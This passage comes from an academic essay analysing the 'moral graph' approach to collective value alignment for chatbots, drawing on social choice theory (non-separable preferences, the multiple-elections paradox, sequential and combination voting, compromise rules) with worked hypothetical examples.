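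Research on other methods offers some support for this view. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues tested a procedure called Axies in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*. In Axies, a small group of people reads citizens' opinions and works out the values behind them. Software selects opinions that differ as much as possible from those the readers have already seen, so that they don't have to read tens of thousands. Two groups of three readers drew up lists of values for two contexts, COVID-19 measures and sustainable energy.

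Liscio and colleagues then asked two policy experts and 72 online workers to compare these lists with a standard list of general values. They found that the new values were more specific to their context and better for labelling opinions, and that the lists did not depend on who carried out the procedure. This suggests that different people can find similar values in the same evidence once they agree on the context.

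But the researchers chose the two contexts themselves, so the study doesn't show that different people would draw the same boundaries. Liscio and colleagues say that physical health is probably not a relevant value for sharing information on social media, unless the discussion is about the health effects of using computers, which they treat as a different context. So whoever decides which of these contexts a discussion belongs to also decides whether health counts as relevant.

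A similar study could test moral graphs. Two groups, or two language models, could independently write contexts for the same scenarios, and researchers could compare the winners each set of contexts produces with the same population. If the winners mostly agreed, organisers would have less reason to worry about where the boundaries between contexts are drawn.

The process also lost a boundary that one participant in the trial supplied. In the transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, the participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card objected to using it for other faiths. The interviewing chatbot replied that the card was specific to the participant and would not guide interactions with all users. But the card entered the shared graph without the restriction to fellow Christians.

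Recording the boundary would not have settled the matter, because other people might reject it. A Muslim user could reasonably object to a chatbot that supports Christians in their faith but not Muslims in theirs. Participants' reasons can show where a boundary might go, but someone still has to decide whether it is fair to the people on either side.

### Who could contest a context

Participants in the trial could ask for changes to their cards, but the published procedure gave them no way to say that a context was too broad or that two contexts should be merged. The organisers could address this by using the existing interview to ask participants when they would stop applying their value, and by asking other participants to judge disputed boundaries.

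Klingefjord and colleagues want anyone to be able to trace a chatbot's reply back to the values behind it and check that the process was fair. Their demonstration shows the context above each card, so a user of the finished chatbot could see if it had misread the situation and correct it. But a user who objected to where the context's boundary was drawn would have no vote to examine, because a language model wrote the context.

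If the organisers published every judgement with its context, including judgements about links left out of the graph, outside researchers could merge contexts in different ways, recalculate the winners and report which ones change. A value that wins under most reasonable ways of drawing the contexts would deserve more confidence than a value that wins under only one.

None of this settles who has the final say over how contexts are drawn. An and Du say the field has yet to work out who should choose the principles and weights behind a learned voting rule, and how others can contest those choices. These questions are at least as pressing for contexts, because a boundary between them can look like a neutral description rather than a choice.

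Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether people who arrive with political slogans still feel their cards represent them, and left the threat from sophisticated bad actors to later work. A developer could make guidance win without persuading or deceiving any participant, by replacing the contexts for minors and adults with "when advising someone on a personal decision" and collecting most of the judgements from stories about teenagers.

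## Whether judgements about one context depend on the others

Even if the organisers draw the contexts fairly, settling each one on its own works only if participants' judgements are separable, meaning that what someone thinks about one context doesn't depend on the results in the others. Supporters of the moral graph need this to be true most of the time. Critics can argue that judgements often aren't separable, or that separability guarantees too little even when it holds.

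Beveridge and Calaway (2020), in *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters*, give the example of a shopper who ranks her options from best to worst as burgers and buns, burgers alone, nothing, and buns alone. Her preference for burgers is separable because she wants them with or without buns, but her preference for buns isn't, because she wants them only if she has burgers. If someone asked her only about buns, she would have to guess whether there would be any burgers.

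Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge (2018), in *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem*, describe a voter who supports a higher property tax only if a proposal to improve the roads also passes. The voter can't state that condition on the ballot. A participant can't state such a condition in a wisdom judgement either, because each judgement compares two values in a single context.

### An outcome that everyone ranks last

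Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, showed that when preferences are not separable (what a voter wants on one question depends on the results of others), majority voting on each question can choose an outcome that every voter ranks last. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* illustrates this with three flatmates who vote on buying a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. All three like every idea, but each privately believes that the flat can't afford everything. If each votes for a different pair, all three purchases pass by two votes to one.

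The same thing could happen with a chatbot that may tell users what to do in some contexts but not others. Suppose three participants consider whether it should do this or help users work out their own answer.

| Participant | Health | Money | Relationships | Ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Directive | Directive | Reflective | Directive in all three |
| Max | Directive | Reflective | Directive | Directive in all three |
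| Nora | Reflective | Directive | Directive | Directive in all three |
| Majority | Directive | Directive | Directive | |

All three think some directive advice is useful, but that people would stop thinking for themselves if a chatbot told them what to do about everything. If Y stands for directive and N for reflective, their first choices are YYN, YNY and NYY. A majority vote in each context gives YYY, which all three consider the worst of the eight combinations.

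Ana, Ben and Chloe's first choices had the same pattern, with comfort in place of directive advice. If their judgements are separable and they care equally about every context, choosing comfort in every context would not lose a direct vote against any other combination. The two groups' moral graphs would have the same structure, but Ana, Ben and Chloe would get a defensible compromise, while the other group would get the result it most wanted to avoid.

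Two contexts are enough for an outcome nearly as bad. If an odd number of participants all judge two contexts with two values each, at least one participant must have chosen the winning pair. But there may be only one such person, and all the others may rank that pair last, as in an example adapted from *Trouble in Direct Democracy*. Of 25,461 people, 12,730 want a chatbot to recommend professional help only to users in distress, and another 12,730 want it to do so only for users facing a medical decision. Both groups think that never recommending it is the worst policy. The one remaining person never wants the recommendation, so the vote in each context goes against recommending help by 12,731 to 12,730.

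It is hard to say how often people's judgements depend on one another in this way. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible outcomes, which a voter could rank in 40,320 ways, and only 96 of those rankings are fully separable. But people don't rank outcomes at random. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009) observe in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* that voters often have little difficulty ranking the candidates for one seat without considering who will fill the others.

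Judgements about one context are more likely to depend on the others when there is a specific reason for it. For example, *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) studies voters who may worry about the total cost of several proposals. A similar concern would apply to a chatbot if its directive advice did little harm in any one context but made users dependent when they got it everywhere. Lacy and Niou report a real example of the multiple-elections paradox from a vote on the internet, though a single case can't show how common the problem is.

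Participants in the 2023 trial had little reason to think about totals. They judged stories about a fictional person who changed values, and a person who gives a friend firm advice isn't advising millions of others at the same time. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a human, for example in therapy. So participants' judgements could look separable when they think about a person but no longer be separable when they think about a chatbot.

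### The participant who set a condition

The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card brought up other contexts by accepting the card only for fellow Christians. The interviewing chatbot replied that ChatGPT would respect other users' beliefs in their own conversations, which was what the participant objected to. It then asked whether the card was satisfactory as it stood, and the participant said no. When the chatbot asked whether the card was satisfactory for the participant's own interactions with ChatGPT, the participant said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked them and ended the interview.

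The participant held the same position throughout, but the question changed from how ChatGPT should treat users in general to how it should treat this participant. The narrower question was easier to agree on, though its answer couldn't justify a card that might guide conversations with any user.

This doesn't prove that the participant's judgements were non-separable. The participant may have wanted ChatGPT to support Christians in their faith but not Muslims in theirs, and held each view regardless of what ChatGPT did for the other group. A graph with a separate context for each faith could record both views. The judgements would be non-separable if the participant thought that a chatbot that was going to encourage every religion should stay out of religion altogether. The interviewer never asked about this.

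### Even-handedness between groups

Other participants might care most about ChatGPT treating every faith alike. That value concerns several contexts, because nobody can tell from a conversation with a Christian whether a Muslim would have been treated the same way. In a hypothetical example, 100 participants decide whether a chatbot should support users in their faith or stay neutral about it.

| Participants | First choice | Christian users | Muslim users |
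|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Support Christians only | Support | Neutral |
| 30 | Support both, or failing that neither | Support | Support |
| 30 | Support neither, or failing that both | Neutral | Neutral |
| Majority | | Support (70–30) | Neutral (70–30) |

If everyone answers according to their first choice, the chatbot will support Christians and stay neutral with Muslims, each by a majority of 70%. But 60 of the 100 participants object to any unequal treatment. In a direct vote, either support for both groups or neutrality towards both would beat this result by 60 to 40.

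A values card about treating all faiths alike wouldn't be enough to prevent this. The card could win in both contexts, but applying it to a Christian would still require information about what the chatbot does for Muslims. A link can't express the requirement either, since each link applies to only one context.

Supporters of the moral graph could reply that the organisers should use a single context, such as "when advising a religious user". The chatbot would then have the same winning value for everyone, which 60 of the 100 participants would prefer to the unequal result. The trial offers some support for this approach, because the winning value in its branch on religion, "Faith-anchored personal growth", could apply to any faith. But the scenario was about a Christian girl, so the participants who endorsed that value probably had a Christian in mind.

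Merging contexts also requires the organisers to know in advance where people expect equal treatment. For example, someone might accept a plain factual answer to the trial's question about the January 6 rioters' weapons only if ChatGPT would be as plain about a riot by the other political side, but the trial had no scenario about one. Participants would also have to judge which differences between users matter, because equal treatment isn't always right. Many people would want a chatbot to treat minors and adults differently.

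### What separable judgements guarantee

If everyone's judgements are separable, the context-by-context majority beats every combination that differs from it in only one context, so it can't lose to all the others. In the example about faith, it lost to both combinations that differed from it in one context. This was possible only because 60 participants' judgements about one group depended on how the other was treated.

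Separability also prevents Lena, Max and Nora's result. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* states that a voter with separable preferences always ranks the exact opposite of their first choice last, because any other combination contains at least one value they favour, and replacing that value would make the combination worse for them. So if most participants ranked YYY last, most would have chosen NNN, and N would have won every context.

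These guarantees apply to majority winners, but not always to PageRank winners. They are also of little use for comparing combinations that differ in several contexts at once. Even when judgements are separable, the result can be one that every participant would vote to replace with such a combination.

### When everyone prefers the opposite

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe's judgements are separable, but each person cares most about the context in which they were outvoted by the other two. Each gives that context a weight of 3 and the other two contexts a weight of 1 each.

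| Participant | Outvoted in | Weight that comfort everywhere satisfies | Weight that candour everywhere satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | User shares their writing | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Ben | User faces a decision | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Chloe | User is in distress | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |

All three would rather have a chatbot that is candid in every context than the comforting one that won. Yet each got the value they preferred in two of the three contexts, and two thirds of the group supported each winning value.

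Benoît and Kornhauser give a similar example, in which three voters elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief in a local election. Each voter cares most about the one office where their candidate loses, so all three prefer the losing candidates to the winners. Benoît and Kornhauser attribute the problem to the ballot, which doesn't contain enough information about how voters rank whole groups of officials.

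In *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003) connect this problem to the multiple-elections paradox. They call an outcome Pareto optimal if no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. They prove that a voting rule guarantees a Pareto optimal outcome for all separable preferences exactly when it always picks a combination that at least one voter chose.

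The proof has two cases. If a voter chose the winning combination, no other combination can be better for everyone, because that voter likes the winning one best. If nobody chose it, every voter disagrees with it on at least one question, and each might care about that question more than all the others together. They would then all prefer the exact opposite combination, which gives each of them what they want on the question they care about most.

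Whenever nobody chose the winning combination, the votes are consistent with everybody preferring its opposite. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver show that if a group applies the same rule to every question and counts all voters equally, no rule can avoid this with three or more questions, or with an even number of voters. With two questions and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only such rule that avoids it.

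Benoît and Kornhauser extend the result to elections with more than two candidates for a seat, and to rules that give some voters more influence or differ from seat to seat. They find that with at least three seats, or with two seats and at least three candidates for one of them, only a dictatorship always avoids outcomes that everyone would reject. A dictatorship avoids them because one voter always gets their favourite combination.

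The theorem is about elections, but it would also cover a moral graph if participants' judgements came from complete rankings of the values in each context. PageRank chooses each context's winner using only the judgements made in that context, just as officials fill each seat using only the votes for that seat. Another method that chose each winner separately wouldn't help, because it would also lack information about how participants compare one context with another.

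The theorems show that a guarantee is impossible, not that one participant should choose all the values. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver leave open how often the problem occurs, but note that it can't occur if everyone gives all questions equal importance, because the majority result then has the highest total agreement. Cuhadaroglu and Laine (2012) identify the largest class of separable preferences for which majority voting on each question always avoids the problem.

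The problem also becomes less plausible when people are on the winning side most of the time. Since no voter in Los Angeles County chose the winning side on all 28 propositions, the ballots don't strictly rule out that everyone there would have preferred the opposite result. But a voter who was on the winning side 25 times would have to care more about the other three propositions than about those 25 together. With only three contexts, one strong concern is enough to make a voter prefer the opposite result.

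### How strongly participants care

Participants in the trial could answer yes, no or not sure. These answers didn't show how strongly they cared. Someone with a slight leaning and someone who would refuse to use the resulting chatbot could both answer yes. "Not sure" could come from someone who doesn't care or from someone who cares a great deal but can't decide.

Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the process on a five-point scale, so they could have added a similar scale to the wisdom judgements. But one person's 5 may mean the same as another person's 3. It would be more useful to ask each participant which of two contexts they would rather get their way in. The answers would show whether people tend to lose in the contexts they care about most, without researchers having to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

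We might expect some people to be outvoted in the contexts they care about most. Members of a religious minority, for example, may be outvoted in the contexts about their own faith, and may care about those far more than about homework or creative writing. Other people may be outvoted in contexts they care less about, since someone with an unusual view about homework may not hold it very strongly.

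The trial's software may have captured some of this by accident, because it matched stories to people's own values, which they probably cared about more than the average participant did. But once two people judged the same story, their answers counted equally.

Klingefjord and colleagues could object that strength of desire is irrelevant, because participants judge which value is wiser, not what they want. That is some reason not to give intense demands more weight. But a person can be equally confident in two judgements and still think that following the wrong value would do much more harm in one context than in the other, and a developer who wanted to act wisely would need to know that.

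### An experiment to measure dependence

Bjorkman and colleagues test a voter's ranking by fixing the outcomes of all but one question in different ways and checking whether the voter's preference on the remaining question changes. Researchers could adapt this test to measure dependence between contexts.

To test for this dependence in a moral graph, researchers would tell a participant that a chatbot will be candid with users facing a decision, then ask whether comfort or candour is wiser for users in distress. Later in the session, they would say instead that the chatbot will comfort users facing a decision, and repeat the question. The questions should be about a chatbot that talks to many people, since a story about one person could hide the dependence.

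Some people change their answers for no reason, so a control group would receive the same information both times. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the other group changed their answers, the difference would be evidence of dependence. With about 200 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. A sample of 500, like the trial's, would therefore be enough to test one pair of contexts.

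Ten contexts form 45 pairs, so researchers should start with the pairs where they have reason to expect dependence. These include pairs of contexts that differ only in the user's religion or politics, and pairs that can arise in the same conversation, such as comforting a frightened patient and then helping them choose a treatment.

Testing contexts in pairs would miss some cases. Lena wants directive advice about health even if she knows the chatbot will be directive about money, but not if it will be directive about relationships as well. To detect her concern, researchers would have to specify the chatbot's behaviour in both other contexts. They could vary the number of contexts in which it gives directive advice and see whether support for adding another falls as the number rises.

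How strongly a person cares about one context can also depend on the others. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* describes a person who always likes to add chocolate syrup, milk or ice cream to a dessert. If they are having ice cream and can add only one other ingredient, they choose syrup, but without ice cream they choose milk. Their preference for each ingredient is separable, but their choice between syrup and milk isn't. Researchers who ask participants which of two contexts matters more should therefore also repeat that question with different outcomes in a third context.

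If the control group changed its answers as often as everyone else, supporters of the moral graph would have the evidence for separability that the trial didn't provide. If the extra changes were concentrated in a few pairs of contexts, the organisers could ask about those pairs together and keep most contexts separate. They could also settle one context in a pair before asking about the other, since Lacy and Niou find that voting in sequence prevents outcomes that everyone ranks last.

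## What it takes for participants to endorse a combination

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that participants' judgements are separable. Supporters and critics of the moral graph could still disagree about whether participants endorse the winning combination, because "endorse" can mean at least four things:

- agreeing with the winning value in every context
- agreeing with the winning values in most contexts
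- preferring the whole combination to a named alternative
- accepting the combination because a fair procedure produced it

The invented participants from earlier sections show how far apart these can be. In the table below, the named alternative is the exact opposite of the winning combination.

| Participants | Agree with every winner | Agree with most winners | Prefer the winners to their opposite |
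|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chloe, if all contexts matter equally | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe, if each cares most about the context they lost | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Lena, Max and Nora | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Dan, Eve, Fay, Gil and Hal | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If we count only people who agree with everything, Dan's group has the best result, although it is the only one in which a majority lost most of the time. We can't work out from these judgements whether anyone would accept the result as fair, so we would have to ask them.

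### Why full agreement almost always fails

Suppose a share *q* of participants supports the winner in each of *m* contexts, and knowing someone's view in one context doesn't help predict their view in another. The share that agrees with every winner is *q*^*m*. With 90% support in each of ten contexts, that is about 35%. With fifty contexts it is about 0.5%, or two or three people in a sample of 500.

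| Support in each context | Number of contexts | Agree with every winner | Agree with more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 35% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 50 | 0.5% | Almost 100% |
| 60% | 10 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 60% | 50 | Almost 0% | 90% |

If a graph has fifty contexts and every winner has 90% support, nearly every participant objects to at least one winner, though few people would say the graph had been forced on an unwilling public. For half of the participants to agree with all fifty winners, each winner would need about 98.6% support. Adding contexts makes a participant less likely to agree with every winner but more likely to agree with most of them, because a person's wins and losses even out over a longer list.

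A list of choices can match no voter's ballot exactly, even if a single group drew up the whole list. Brams and colleagues cite a study of California's 1964 general election, for which the *Los Angeles Times* published recommendations on 19 propositions. Nobody in a sample of about 1,300 voters followed all of the recommendations, or even all but one.

The objection that nobody endorses the whole is therefore, on its own, as weak against a large moral graph as it was against the 28 California propositions of 1990.

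A more specific objection still holds when some other combination has many more exact supporters than the winning one. The number of contexts can't be the reason for this, because if people's views in different contexts are unrelated, the combination of majority winners is still the most popular. In the example with ten contexts, 35% agree with all ten winners, while the next most popular combinations, which differ in a single context, have about 4% each. People's views must therefore be correlated, as they were on California's three environmental bonds. This can happen even if everyone's judgements are separable.

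The objection also still applies to small graphs. With three contexts and 90% support in each, about 73% of participants should agree with all three outcomes, so if nobody did, the organisers would have to explain why.

### Agreeing with most of the winners

The figures in the table depend on the generous assumption that people's views are unrelated. If views cluster, the same participants may lose repeatedly. Fritsch describes a guarantee that generalises the rule of three-fourths and holds however views are correlated. If the majorities average at least 1 − *α*/2, the share of people who disagree with most of the results is less than *α*.

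When the winning majorities average 90%, *α* is 20%, so fewer than one participant in five can be on the losing side in most contexts. But even with 90% support in each of ten contexts, it is possible that no participant agrees with all ten winners.

Agreeing with most of the winners is still a weak test of endorsement. Someone who agrees with only 26 of fifty winners passes it, as does someone who agrees with 49 but finds the last one intolerable. The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card, for example, might have been happy with everything a chatbot did about homework but still rejected it for encouraging Muslims in their faith.

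### Why separate totals can't settle the matter

Two hypothetical elections each have three voters and three offices. The ballots are DDR, DRD and RDD in the mixed election, and DDD, DDD and RRR in the polarised one. The Democrats win every office by two votes to one in both elections, but nobody voted for the winning combination, DDD, in the mixed election, while two of the three voters did in the polarised one.

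Which electorate is better off depends on how we measure agreement. In the mixed election, everyone gets two of the three winners they wanted. In the polarised election, two people get all three and the third gets none. The polarised result is better if we count the people who agree with every winner, and the mixed result is better if we count those who agree with most of them.

The totals do set some limits. If two thirds of a large group support the winner in each of three contexts, the share that agrees with at least two of the winners is between half and all of the group. The share that agrees with all three can be anything from zero to two thirds.

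Saari and his co-author, Katri Sieberg, trace such problems to lost information. They devised a geometric method that covers votes on a single bundled bill as well as votes on separate initiatives. A bundled vote on a chatbot would show how many people accept the whole combination, but not which contexts the opponents objected to.

To tell a mixed group from a polarised one, the organisers of a moral graph need judgements about several contexts from the same person. The trial's data cover an even smaller share of the possible sets of three links than of the possible pairs, because 500 participants who judged three stories each could cover at most 500 of the 161,700 sets of three in a graph with 100 links.

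Constantinescu and Wattenhofer require a proposal to have more support than opposition, which they call a "global constraint" because it applies to the proposal as a whole. Organisers who wanted to impose the same condition on a moral graph would need to collect fuller data from each participant or ask them directly about the combination as a whole.

### Preferring the combination to an alternative

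Developers have to release some model, so it matters whether people prefer the one trained on the moral graph to the one they would otherwise get. That depends on the alternative. The exact opposite of the winning combination is an unrealistic alternative, because no company is likely to build a chatbot that follows the losing value in all fifty contexts.

Requiring the combination to beat every possible rival would also be too strict, since sometimes no combination can. It would be more useful to compare it with the same model before training on the graph, or with a model trained on a written constitution.

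Klingefjord and colleagues accept a comparative standard of this kind. They divide legitimacy into two parts. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe the organisers collected views from an appropriate group and counted them appropriately. It has output legitimacy if its results compare well with those of other known processes, seem to be good compromises among the groups concerned, and can be verified in some way.

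For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies of Collective Constitutional AI, a method associated with the AI company Anthropic. Members of the public use the platform Pol.is to submit statements about how an AI should behave and vote on each other's statements. Each study had 300 participants, again representative of the United States. One was about rules for a chatbot in general, and the other was about how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl considering an abortion. The moral graph process scored higher on every survey question the researchers considered relevant.

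The people in each study rated only the process they had taken part in. Nobody compared a moral graph with a constitution, or tried chatbots trained on each. People may also enjoy being interviewed by an attentive chatbot more than voting on strangers' comments, which could raise the ratings without making the winning values any better.

### What participants in the trial approved

Two survey results come closest to measuring endorsement. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and that 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position when they saw it beside two neighbouring values. In the abstract, they write that this second group thought the final moral graph was fair, but each participant had seen only three of its 85 values at this step.

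About 70% of participants also said they had learned something about other people's values, and about 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. These figures are impressive for a process that dealt with abortion and the Capitol riot, and they are good evidence that people accepted the procedure.

The organisers asked nobody about the full set of winners, so participants' answers are not evidence about the combination. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, saying that they collected opinions only about the graph and that full output legitimacy would also depend on what the public thinks of how models trained on it behave. They did not yet know whether users would prefer such a model, and they did not ask whether people thought the organisers had consulted an appropriate group.

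Supporters could reply that accepting the procedure is enough. A voter whose candidate loses a fair election can accept the winner as legitimate without liking the result. Klingefjord and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia also suggests this, since readers can approve of an encyclopedia without reading all of its articles, let alone agreeing with them.

This is a reasonable account of why people should put up with a result they dislike, but fair procedures can produce different results. Grandi notes that Rae and Daudt presented Ostrogorski's paradox as a dilemma between two equally desirable procedures, voting directly on issues and voting for parties. Dan's group faces a similar choice, since voting context by context gives them the comforting chatbot and voting between whole chatbots gives them the candid one.

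Both procedures give each person an equal vote, so anyone who accepts whatever a fair procedure produces would have to accept either chatbot. Their acceptance could make the result legitimate, but it wouldn't show that people wanted comfort rather than candour.

Acceptance also depends on what people know about the procedure. Some participants might reconsider if they learned that a language model had written the contexts, or that nobody had checked how the winning values worked together. The surveys can't show how many would reconsider.

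### Participants, users and everyone else

A participant who judges the whole combination has to consider contexts they may never encounter, while a user encounters only a few. Suppose a graph has fifty contexts, the winner in each has 90% support, whether a person supports one winner doesn't depend on which others they support, and users think like participants. A user who encounters three of the contexts then has a 73% chance of agreeing with all three winners, but only 0.5% of participants would agree with all fifty.

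Supporters of the moral graph could argue that only the users' figure matters, because nobody experiences the full combination. Brams and colleagues make the related observation that most voters do not seem to think, at least consciously, in terms of electing a combination. They add that voters may still worry about divided government and choose candidates accordingly.

Counting users instead of participants doesn't always favour the graph, because the people who encounter a context are often unlike those who judged it. If ten of 500 participants belong to a small religious group, all ten could reject the winning value in the context about their faith, and it would still have 98% support. But most of the users who encounter that context would probably belong to the group, so most of the people who receive the value could reject it.

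A chatbot's answers also affect people outside the conversation, which is why Klingefjord and colleagues argue that AI systems should not simply do what their operators want. They imagine someone who wants a model to persuade people to vote for a political party. Under competitive pressure, the model might develop campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. This could fully satisfy the user while harming everyone else. They therefore say that the people affected by a model should recognise and endorse its values. Many of those people are neither participants nor users.

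Objections to other people's conversations are harder to handle. The participant who did not want ChatGPT to encourage Muslims in their faith would never have seen those conversations. If only users' views counted, the organisers could set this objection aside, and many people would say that a Muslim user has the better claim to decide. But the same rule would exclude participants who want ChatGPT to treat every faith alike, because their concern is also about what it says to others. The organisers would need a reason to listen to one objection and not the other, and they can't get one by counting how many participants hold each view.

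Users can judge how a chatbot treats them, but they can't easily tell whether it is even-handed or whether millions of people are starting to depend on its advice. Participants could consider those questions for the public, but only if the organisers showed them how the winning values work together.

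## Ways to choose or check the whole combination

The most direct remedy is to let participants vote on whole combinations. In the example about faith, 40 of 100 participants wanted a chatbot to support only Christian users, and the other 60 wanted it to treat Christian and Muslim users alike. Separate votes on each group led to support for Christian users only. A ballot listing all four combinations would let participants consider the two groups together.

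The result still depends on how votes are counted. If each participant could choose only one combination, supporting Christians only would win with 40 votes, because the other 60 would split evenly between supporting both groups and supporting neither. Brams and colleagues suggest approval voting, in which people vote for every combination they find acceptable. If the 60 approved both policies that treat the groups equally, and the 40 approved only their first choice, each equal policy would get 60 votes and supporting Christians only would get 40. A second vote could then decide between the two equal policies.

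Brams and colleagues also consider the Borda count, in which each person ranks the combinations and a combination earns more points the higher it is ranked. Ana could then rank "comfort in every context" near the bottom if she thought false praise did serious harm.

Both methods become impractical as the number of contexts grows, because each new two-value context doubles the number of combinations. Brams and colleagues think that ranking more than about eight combinations would burden voters, so a ballot could cover only three contexts. Ten contexts would produce 1,024 combinations, and fifty would produce about a quadrillion.

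Organisers could offer a shortlist, but whoever wrote it would have a lot of power over the result. Brams and colleagues call packaging the options a difficult practical problem, even for a legislature choosing between sets of amendments. Combination voting would therefore suit a few small clusters of contexts where an experiment had shown that judgements depend on one another. Organisers would also need to ask about a chatbot's behaviour in several situations instead of using stories about one person.

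### Settling contexts one after another

Organisers could instead settle one context, announce the winner, and then ask about the next. Lena, Max and Nora each wanted directive advice in two of three contexts, and all of them ranked directive advice everywhere last. Suppose they follow their first choices on health and money, and directive advice wins both by two votes to one. When they vote on relationships, they know that a third directive result would produce the outcome they all want least, so all three choose the reflective approach.

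Voting on one context per round, with each result announced before the next, fits a moral graph better than combination voting does. Different people could take part in each round, because only the announced results have to carry over, and each interview could stay short. But fifty contexts would take fifty rounds, and later participants would have to read a long list of earlier results. Organisers could shorten the process by running unrelated contexts at the same time.

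The order of the contexts also affects which combination wins. Lena's favourite wins if relationships come last, Max's if money does, and Nora's if health does. Whoever sets the order chooses which of these combinations wins, even if everyone answers honestly.

People who can predict later votes may not answer honestly. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) gives the example of three residents who vote on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court. The first resident wants both. She knows that the other two would reject the court if the pool passed, but that everyone would accept the court if the pool failed. She would rather have only the court than only the pool, so she votes against the pool.

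Xia and colleagues prove that, with ten yes-or-no issues and at least 201 voters, strategic voting of this kind can choose a combination that every voter ranks among the bottom seven of the 1,024. All the voters can also agree that 969 other combinations are better. Changing the order of the issues doesn't always help. With at least 2,048 voters, there are preferences for which every order leads to the same winner, and everyone ranks it among the bottom 12.

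Xia and colleagues constructed these worst cases on the assumption that all voters know one another's preferences, but strangers in a 15-minute online study don't. If people answer honestly, and their judgement in each context depends only on earlier results, the worst case is milder, but even the voter who likes the winner best may rank it only between 32nd and 64th from the bottom of the 1,024 combinations.

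The guarantee is stronger if everyone considers each issue more important than all the later ones together. At least half of the voters then rank the winner in the top half of the combinations. This is a reason to start with the contexts that participants think matter most, if they roughly agree on which those are.

Sequential voting does not help people whose judgements are separable. Xia and colleagues show that in that case it gives the same result as voting on each issue separately, even if everyone votes strategically. Dan, Eve and Fay would still lose in two of their three contexts.

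### A compromise that survives a vote

Dan's group needs a different remedy. Comfort won all three contexts by three votes to two, but only Gil and Hal agreed with most of the results. The organisers could replace comfort with candour for users who share their writing and keep it in the other two contexts.

| Participant | Agrees with comfort everywhere in | Agrees with the compromise in |
|---|---|---|
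| Dan | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Eve | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Fay | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gil | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Hal | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

One change raises the number of people who agree with most of the results from two to four. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that there is always a compromise like this, a combination that matches the majority on more than half of the issues and has at least as many supporters as opponents. They also give a method that finds one quickly, even when there are many issues.

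We can use the table to follow Fritsch and Wattenhofer's proof for an odd number of issues. They weight each combination that matches the majority in more than half of the contexts by its number of matches minus its number of mismatches. Comfort everywhere has weight 3, and the three combinations with a single candid context have weight 1 each, so the total is 6. Dan supports two of the combinations with weight 1, which is a third of the total weight, and he also agrees with the majority in a third of the contexts. Gil supports all of the weight and agrees with the majority in every context.

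The two shares are equal for every possible participant, so the average support across the weighted combinations equals participants' average agreement with the majority, which is at least 50%. At least one of the combinations must have support equal to or above that average. In Dan's group the average is 60%, so some combination must have at least three supporters out of five, and the compromise has four.

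A combination that matches the majority in more than half of the contexts can still differ from it in many others, since the guarantee is only six matches in ten contexts, or 26 in fifty. In the earlier example with 19 participants and ten contexts, where comfort won every context by ten to nine, no combination with more than six comforting contexts survives a vote. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that determining whether a particular group can exceed the guarantee by even one match is NP-hard, so checking may be very slow when there are many contexts.

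Another way to measure how close a compromise is to the majority results is to count the individual opinions it satisfies. In an example from Fritsch and Wattenhofer, nine voters could reach a combination with majority support by reversing one result that passed six to three, which would satisfy three fewer opinions. Reversing two results that passed five to four would also work and would satisfy only two fewer. With three topics, some combination with majority support always satisfies at least five sixths as many opinions as the majority results do. With more than a thousand topics, the share that can be guaranteed is at most about 79%.

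The guarantee also holds when contexts differ in importance, if everyone uses the same weights. Baharav and colleagues prove that some combination with majority support then matches the majority in contexts that carry more than half of the total weight. But if people weight the contexts in even two different ways, every combination with majority support may be far from the results of the weighted votes. Among the 13 participants who judged two contexts in an earlier example, comfort won the weighted vote in both, but a majority would oppose any combination that kept comfort in the first. Replacing comfort there would overturn the weighted result in the context that carried 60% of the group's average weight.

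A compromise also makes some people worse off. Fay agreed with one result before the change and agrees with none after it. The organisers could have reversed either of the other contexts instead, but then Eve or Dan would have agreed with no result, and there is no reason in the votes to prefer one choice over another. Klingefjord and colleagues could make the more fundamental objection that, if participants judged comfort wiser for users who share their writing, the compromise makes the chatbot follow the less wise value there to please more people overall. This objection is stronger if the majority was 90% than if it was three to two.

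The method also needs more data than a moral graph contains, because the organisers must know how each participant would judge the values in every context. The organisers could recruit a separate panel to provide these judgements once the winning values were known. Each member would judge only the winning value and its closest rival in each context, which is feasible for ten contexts but tiring for fifty.

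### Giving each group a share of the decisions

A result may satisfy most people and still give a minority nothing. Suppose 60 participants want comfort in all ten contexts and 40 want candour in all ten. Majority voting makes the chatbot comforting in every context, and no compromise is necessary because 60 people fully support that result. A proportional rule would choose comfort in six contexts and candour in four.

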